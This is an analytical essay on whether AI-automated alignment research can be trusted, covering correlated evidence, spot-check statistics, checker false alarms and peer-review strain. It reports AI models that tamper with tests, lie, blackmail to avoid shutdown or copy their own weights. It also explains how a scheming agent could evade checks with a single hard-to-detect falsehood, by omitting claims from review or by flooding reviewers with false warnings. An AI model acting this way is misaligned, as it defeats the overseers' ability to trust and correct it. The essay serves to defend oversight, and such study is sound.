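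The last reason is a conjecture that aligning a superintelligence may eventually require arguments people can't follow. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. Wen and colleagues could understand all their agents' ideas, including the strange ones, and verifying them took much less time than coming up with them would have. But they expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if developers reward agents only for results.

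Nobody has tested the combined claim that AI-generated alignment research contains more errors after human review than comparable human research does. Bowkis and colleagues say only that it could be true. The calculation for shared assumptions doesn't depend on this claim, since ten human studies with the same blind spot would give the same multiplier of 5.

### Criticism of the argument

One criticism of Bowkis and colleagues is that they worry too much about false confidence. People will know that AI-generated research contains errors, even if they can't tell where, and will give it less weight. Many already ask for stronger evidence that code works when an AI wrote it. On this view, the main problem is wasted effort, because millions of AI-written papers might change people's minds no more than thousands of human-written ones would.

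People will probably discount AI research, but discounting each paper separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a cautious developer lets each of the ten studies multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 3. Together they still multiply the odds by 58 (1.5¹⁰), more than ten times the correct figure, and with 100 studies the error would be enormous. The developer has to limit how much the whole body of research can count, which requires some idea of what the papers have in common.

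Another objection is that people can supervise more of this work than the paper implies. Engineers who verify robots and other physical systems measure coverage. They list the situations that matter, record which ones their tests exercised, and search for kinds of situation missing from the list. A developer could do the same with a model, which would make part of the question "have we tested enough?" measurable. This would be an improvement, but coverage can't show that a proxy is relevant to alignment or that two studies fail independently. It is also of limited use if the model behaves differently because someone is testing it.

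The paper may also assume too modest a kind of research. Some people hope that AI agents will build a theory of intelligence from the ground up, so that nobody has to infer safety from hundreds of experiments. A sound theory would make combining evidence much simpler. But people would have to judge whether the theory was right, and they are worst at evaluating this kind of conceptual work.

### Starting with what can be measured

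In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith proposes automating empirical work first, because people are better at judging it than conceptual work. The developer would then have agents run huge numbers of experiments to find out which evaluation methods help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, and would use the methods that worked to automate conceptual research.

In one such experiment, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether debate or another kind of AI assistance helps them notice the mistakes. In another, they could train an AI on problems of difficulty 1, check how it does at difficulty 2, and use the result to predict its behaviour at difficulty 3, where nobody can check the answers. Carlsmith acknowledges that this second approach fails if the AI is scheming, because it could behave well at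 the levels people can check.

He also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one so good. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. The developer therefore needs evidence about what its agents are trying to do as well as about their papers, and better experiments could provide some of it.

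This plan is probably the best available order of work, and a developer can recover from most mistakes along the way by repeating bad experiments before it deploys anything. But Carlsmith accepts that the safety case at the end is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine the evidence, and that after a flawed one "you might not get to 'try again'". He hopes that the first safety case, for a model about as good at alignment research as the best humans, won't need major conceptual advances. If he is wrong, the developer will need those advances before it has a trustworthy way to automate conceptual work.

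A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that conceptual work matters a great deal even in ordinary science. The reader had found very different published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, and thought that one figure rested on a false, unstated assumption. More measurements might only have suggested that biology is messy. If the objection is right, a developer that postpones conceptual work may miss the shared assumptions in its empirical results.

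Leike and Anthropic also want to start with problems that have a clear measure of success. If agents find ways for a weak teacher to train a strong student, and these work across many subjects, Anthropic could use them to train agents to judge fuzzier things, such as how well someone has planned a research project. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike adds that where no metric exists, researchers could write a scoring rubric and refine it until agents struggle to game it.

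The results so far are only mildly encouraging, since the methods from the April experiment transferred unevenly to other tasks, and the one the team tried on a production model brought no significant gain. Bowkis and colleagues raise a more basic problem. If nobody can judge a task's results, nobody can directly measure whether a skill has carried over to it. A developer can check each step until the tasks become too hard to evaluate, and must then trust that the pattern continues. If the first such task is assessing a model that could escape human control, the developer may discover too late that the pattern did not continue.

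Repeated replication, which Leike also relies on, protects well against chance. But if the replications share the original assumption, they add rows to the table above without raising its limit. A developer also can't check every fuzzy judgement separately, because such judgements occur throughout the project, as a reader points out in a comment on *Alignment is not solved*.

### Correction through iteration

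Science has often recovered from bad judgement. For decades, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually led physicists to abandon the idea.

AI developers can point to a faster example in *Alignment is not solved*, where Leike writes that he was getting nervous in early 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to tamper with tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, which Anthropic largely reduced before release. Automated audits then showed large improvements within six months. Most of the early models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down, but fairly simple training data cut this kind of misbehaviour to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

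This is good evidence that developers can fix the failures they notice, but weaker evidence about the failures they miss, because the audits that measured the improvement also guided the fixes. Suppose a model has 20 faults and the audits can detect 18. Once the developer has fixed those 18, the audits will find no faults, even though two remain. Leike himself says that alignment is still "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what current models do.

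How much an unnoticed fault matters depends on what the model can do. If a chatbot flatters its users, its developer can apologise and retrain it. A small, closely monitored release may also expose faults that testing missed. Retraining and limited releases don't help much against a scheming model that behaves well until it can prevent anyone from correcting it, which is the case Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. Accepting the 1-in-6 risk from the ten studies would be reckless for such a model, though it might be tolerable for a system that people can switch off and repair.

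Repeated handovers add to the danger. If each generation of agents helps to assess the next, and each assessment has an independent 5% chance of approving a scheming model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). After the first mistake, later assessments would depend partly on research by a model with a motive to corrupt them.

### Proposed remedies

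Bowkis and colleagues propose several ways to improve the final judgement, but they report no results for any of them.

The most straightforward approach is to test agents on finished research that they can't have seen in training. An agent would receive a project's notes, code and meeting records up to some point and try to continue the work, and researchers would compare its conclusions with the human team's. Carlsmith suggests a version in which physicists who don't know string theory use an AI to try to reproduce recent results in it. The closest existing evidence is the pair of shadow evaluations described earlier, in which the agents reported their experiments honestly but drew conclusions that didn't follow. Such tests could show that an agent's judgement is too poor to rely on, but a good result would be harder to interpret, because no finished project has established whether a superhuman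 model is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues would also ask agents to predict sets of related events. This directly tests how well agents combine evidence, because an agent that treats related events as independent will be overconfident, and a scorer can measure that overconfidence.

In a second proposal, from safety engineering, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby suggested using Bayesian belief networks in safety cases. These are diagrams that give each claim or assumption a probability and use arrows to show which ones affect which. For the ten studies, the diagram would have one node for the assumption that the model behaves the same under test, with an 80% chance of being true, and arrows from that node to all ten results. A program could then calculate the multiplier of 5. The diagram could also record that three projects used the same dataset, so that a fault in the data would lower confidence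 in all three.

Drawing the diagram makes people write down their assumptions where others can dispute them, which is an advantage over an unstated judgement. But the diagram contains only the assumptions someone thought of, and its probabilities may be little better than guesses. Putting the chance of failure at 2% instead of 20% would raise the multiplier from 5 to 50. Before 2008, banks priced mortgage investments with explicit models of how defaults were related, but they had estimated those relationships from years in which house prices only rose. When prices fell, borrowers defaulted together far more often than the models predicted.

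Checking the papers two at a time wouldn't find every connection either. Suppose two fair coins are flipped. Paper A is wrong if the first lands heads, paper B is wrong if the second lands heads, and paper C is wrong if the two match. Learning that one paper is wrong leaves each of the other two with the same 50% chance of being wrong. But the chance that all three are wrong is 1/4, when it would be 1/8 if their errors were independent.

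The most unusual proposal is to have an agent periodically replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies that capture their findings. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the original papers' conclusions, and the developer would train the first agent to make those predictions as accurate as possible. People could then examine perhaps five studies carefully instead of skimming a thousand.

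This could make a shared assumption easier to notice, because it would underlie five studies that people had read. But the score rewards agreement with the original papers, whether or not they were right. If all thousand papers assumed that the model behaves the same under test, five studies that repeated the assumption could earn a perfect score. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in having an agent pick out the most important papers, because the developer then has to trust the agent's judgement about which ones matter.

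## How the cost of checking grows

Suppose a developer's agents write 100 papers this year and 10,000 next year, while the developer keeps the same ten human reviewers. If each reviewer works 1,500 hours a year, the team can spend 150 hours on each of this year's papers. Next year it can spend an hour and a half on each, about enough to read the paper once.

AI can do some of the checking as well, so whether the team copes depends on which checks the papers need.

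| Cost | Example | Effect of a hundred times more papers | Main resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per claim | Matching a number to its run | A hundred times more checks | Computing power, plus people for doubtful cases |
| Per experiment | Running the code again | A hundred times more reruns | Computing power |
| Per definition or test | Agreeing what "safe" means in a theorem, or writing a hidden test | Slower growth if papers share them | Expert time |
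| Per judgement | Deciding whether a conclusion follows | A hundred times more judgements | Expert time |

The cost per claim will probably fall fastest as AI improves, because better models can sort more of the doubtful cases and better software can link each number to its source as the agent writes.

A rerun uses about as much computing power as the original experiment. Rerunning every experiment once doubles the developer's computing bill, and rerunning a tenth of them adds 10%, however many papers there are. Cheaper chips may not change this ratio, since agents will probably use them to run bigger experiments. But a developer can buy computing power much more easily than it can find experts. Reruns also avoid the laboratory work that made each cancer-biology replication cost about $53,000.

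Definitions and tests take experts time to produce, but many papers can share them. Sharing definitions saves more time than sharing tests, because a hidden test becomes less useful each time someone uses it to choose a method.

Human judgement limits how many papers the team can check. Suppose a full check takes 150 hours per paper and AI does everything except 15 hours of judgement. The 10,000 papers would still need 150,000 reviewer hours, ten times what the team has. AI can reduce the 15 hours too, for example by finding the relevant line in a log, but at some point the reviewers are only approving a model's judgement.

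### What random spot checks can find

The team could instead check a random sample. If a share q of all claims are false, and a check catches a false claim with probability d, then one check finds a false claim with probability qd. It finds nothing with probability 1 − qd, and n checks all find nothing with probability (1 − qd)ⁿ. So:

chance of finding at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

In the FabScore audit, about 21% of claims fell into the three fabrication categories. If the share of fabricated claims (q) is 0.21 and the probability that a check detects a fabricated claim (d) is 0.9, the chance of detecting at least one in ten checks is 1 − 0.811¹⁰, or about 88%.

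The formula does not include the total number of claims, so ten checks are as informative about a million claims as about a thousand. This makes it one of the few checks that need not take more work as volume grows. However, the sample has to come from many papers. If 21% of the papers contained nothing but false claims and the rest contained none, ten checks on a single paper would find a false claim only about 21% of the time.

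Spot checks become less informative as agents get more careful. In the newest system that FabScore audited, 0.4% of claims were false. Ten checks would have about a 3.5% chance of finding a false claim, and the team would need about 580 to bring that chance back to 88%.

Random checks are also very poor at finding a single false claim that matters. Suppose a paper makes 200 claims, and its conclusion depends on one that is false. If checking a false claim exposes it 90% of the time, ten random checks have a 4.5% chance of catching this one (10/200 × 0.9). To have an 88% chance, the team would have to check 196 of the 200 claims.

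A careless agent makes errors throughout its papers, so checking a small sample soon exposes it. A deceptive agent can mislead the developer with one well-placed falsehood and be accurate everywhere else. It can also choose a falsehood that the check is bad at detecting. If d is 0.2 for that claim, even a reviewer who goes straight to it will miss the falsehood four times out of five.

The team should therefore start with the claims the conclusion depends on. In the invented paper about deception, these include the 15% figure, the control result, and the claim that the tested model came from the training run the paper describes. If the conclusion depends on eight of the 200 claims, checking all eight raises the chance of catching a false one among them from 4.5% to 90%. The other two checks can go to random claims, so that the agent can't assume the rest will go unchecked.

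Choosing the eight claims that matter takes expert judgement and time. If the team lets the agent choose them, a strategic agent can leave out a claim to keep anyone from checking it.

A developer could also penalise an agent in training whenever a spot check catches it cheating. If the team checks 5% of papers and catches 90% of the cheating in those, it catches 4.5% of all cheating. Cheating then increases the agent's expected reward unless the penalty is more than 21 times the gain (0.955 ÷ 0.045). A penalty that large might make agents more honest, but it might also teach them to cheat in ways the check misses.

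### When most flags are false alarms

Running an AI checker on every paper would avoid the sampling problem, but people would have to review the papers it flags. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 papers are corrupted, and the checker has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted papers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound papers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
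| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. If a reviewer needs eight hours to check each one, checking them all takes 4,680 hours, nearly a third of the team's year, and ten corrupted papers still get through.

Improving the checker's recall would hardly help with this. Even with perfect recall, only 17% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% instead would raise that share to 65%.

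The team could also act only on papers that two checkers both flag. If the second checker is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, both would flag 81 corrupted papers and about 25 sound ones, so 77% of those papers would be corrupted. If their errors instead had a correlation of 0.56, as in the earlier test of three leading models as judges, both would flag about 86 corrupted papers and 288 sound ones, so only 23% would be corrupted.

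### Submissions and reviewers in 2025 and 2026

Academic publishing has already faced a milder version of this growth. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly double the 20,569 it received two years earlier (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The previous doubling took eight years. The September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years (Avasthi, 2026).

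Conferences have grown even faster. ICLR's 2026 conference had 18,054 reviewers, who wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. Hiemstra (2026) posted that the 2027 conference had received about 60,000 submissions, roughly three times as many as in 2026. For each paper to get as many reviews as before, the same reviewers would have to write about 13 each.

The shortage is worst among senior reviewers. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) gives figures for the review system shared by ACL and other language-technology conferences.

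| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Qualified area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |
| Submissions per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 | +61% |

Some of this rise may be seasonal, because demand differs between review cycles. The organisers responded by accepting less qualified reviewers and assigning more reviews to authors who had submitted several papers, which they admitted might lower the quality of reviews. They described the problem as too many papers written in good faith, so filtering out junk would not be enough to solve it.

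Conferences can recruit many reviewers quickly, but new reviewers are not necessarily experts. AAAI, another large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). In explaining its policies for 2027, ICLR points out that early-career researchers may not recognise common mistakes in experimental design.

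Experienced reviewers are harder to recruit. To assess workshop proposals, NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 reviewers, mostly from its lists of past top reviewers, and recruited 353. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that rejected Turner's manuscript without review because it had too few reviewers to keep up with submissions.

People also do less of the reading than the number of reviewers suggests. ICML, a machine-learning conference with over 24,000 papers in 2026, randomly assigned some reviewers to a rule that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The rule had almost no effect on scores or decisions, but the experiment did not test whether either group caught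 more errors.

Organisers now have to check the reviewers as well. ICLR had too many reviews for people to screen, so it ran two AI-text detectors on all of them. When both detectors classified a review as entirely AI-written, ICLR alerted the area chair.

In mathematics, checking is delayed partly because few people can judge a given result. At 100 lines an hour, one person could read the new definitions behind Axiom's classification theorem in about 56 hours. But that person would have to know the subject very well, and weeks after the announcement Buzzard had still not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

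OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take more work to check, because about 400 of them came without Lean code. If an expert needed 40 hours to read each of those, the reading alone would take 16,000 hours, more than the ten-person team has in a year.

### Limits on how much authors can submit

In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. The chair of its advisory council told Gault (2026) that a small group of authors had been taking up so much of the moderators' time that good papers could wait days or weeks. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out better rules and tools.

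The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. AI agents could do this even more easily, because a developer can start as many copies as it likes. A quota for agents would therefore have to cover the whole project.

For 2027, ICLR allows each person to appear on at most 20 submissions and to submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without reviewing them and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with authors on the programme committee. But ICLR says many of them were excellent, so the one-paper limit will probably keep out some good work.

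A quota also encourages selective reporting. An agent that has 100 papers but can submit only one will probably pick the paper with the best result, so the reviewers need to know about the other 99.

Avasthi objects that arXiv's cap makes the amount of science that enters the record depend on volunteers' time instead of on how much science people are doing. This is a good objection to limiting what researchers can store, but a much weaker one to limiting what a developer relies on, because an unchecked result is a poor reason to deploy a model. A developer can store all 10,000 papers for other agents to search and count only the checked ones as evidence of safety.

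### Making the generator supply the evidence

A developer could require the agent to supply the evidence needed to check a paper before anyone reads it. Every reported number would need a link to a logged run, every theorem a formal proof, and every citation the passage that supports it. A program would return to the agent any paper that lacked these.

The best argument for this rule is that the generator can supply the evidence with much less work than anyone else would need to reconstruct it. When an agent's software copies a figure such as 15% from a results file, it can save a link to that file with almost no extra work, as Google's ScientistOne already does. A reviewer who starts from the finished paper has to search for the source.

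The rule would also make the work of documentation grow with the amount of research. Before AI, the effort of writing a paper limited how many anyone could submit. That effort no longer protects reviewers, since models can now produce what ICLR calls "paper-shaped objects" for people who can't verify the claims in them. Requiring evidence that is harder to produce than text would restore some of the protection.

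Publishers have already moved some of the burden of checking from reviewers to authors. Since October 2025, arXiv has considered computer science review articles and position papers only after they pass peer review, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). For its 2027 conference, ICLR offered authors private feedback from Google's AI tool before they submitted. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier trial at ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

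AI agents would need stricter rules. ICLR's reviewers never see the tool's feedback, so an author can ignore a serious criticism. A developer could attach the feedback and the agent's reply to the paper. The developer should also limit how many times an agent can revise and resubmit, because an agent with unlimited attempts may learn what the tool misses.

Supplying the evidence also takes work and storage. The logs have to come from a system the agent can't edit, every run has to be saved, and a formal proof can take far more work than an informal one. Reviewers still need judgement, since an agent can supply perfect logs for an experiment with no control.

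Strict automatic rules would send back a lot of sound work. The rule-based number checker described earlier certified only about a third of the traceable results in its final test. If a developer required that checker's approval for every number, most honest papers would fail until the agents learned to label their files more clearly. Agents would probably adapt quickly, but some might stop reporting useful results that are hard to trace.

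The rule's most serious drawback is that it would exclude research without logs or formal proofs. For example, a paper might argue, without running any experiments, that ten safety studies all assume the model behaves the same way when it detects signs of a test. By the earlier calculation, research on that assumption can be more valuable than another hundred well-documented studies that share it.

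An agent could get such a paper past the rule by adding a small experiment or an easy theorem, which would make the paper longer without making its argument easier to judge. It would be better to reserve some of the reviewers' time for conceptual work and accept that they can read only a little of it. If the team set aside 3,000 of its 15,000 hours and spent 15 hours on each paper, it could read 200 papers.

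Warnings need an exception too. Suppose an outside researcher sees one attempt by a model to copy its own weights, but has only a partial transcript because the model's developer keeps the full logs. If the rules required complete records, reviewers would have to reject the report, even though the developer could look up the missing logs. A false warning usually wastes some reviewers' time, while a false reassurance could lead to the release of a dangerous model, so it makes sense to demand more evidence for claims that a model is safe than for warnings. The developer would still have to limit how many warnings its agents could raise, since an agent trying to hide something could overwhelm reviewers with false ones.
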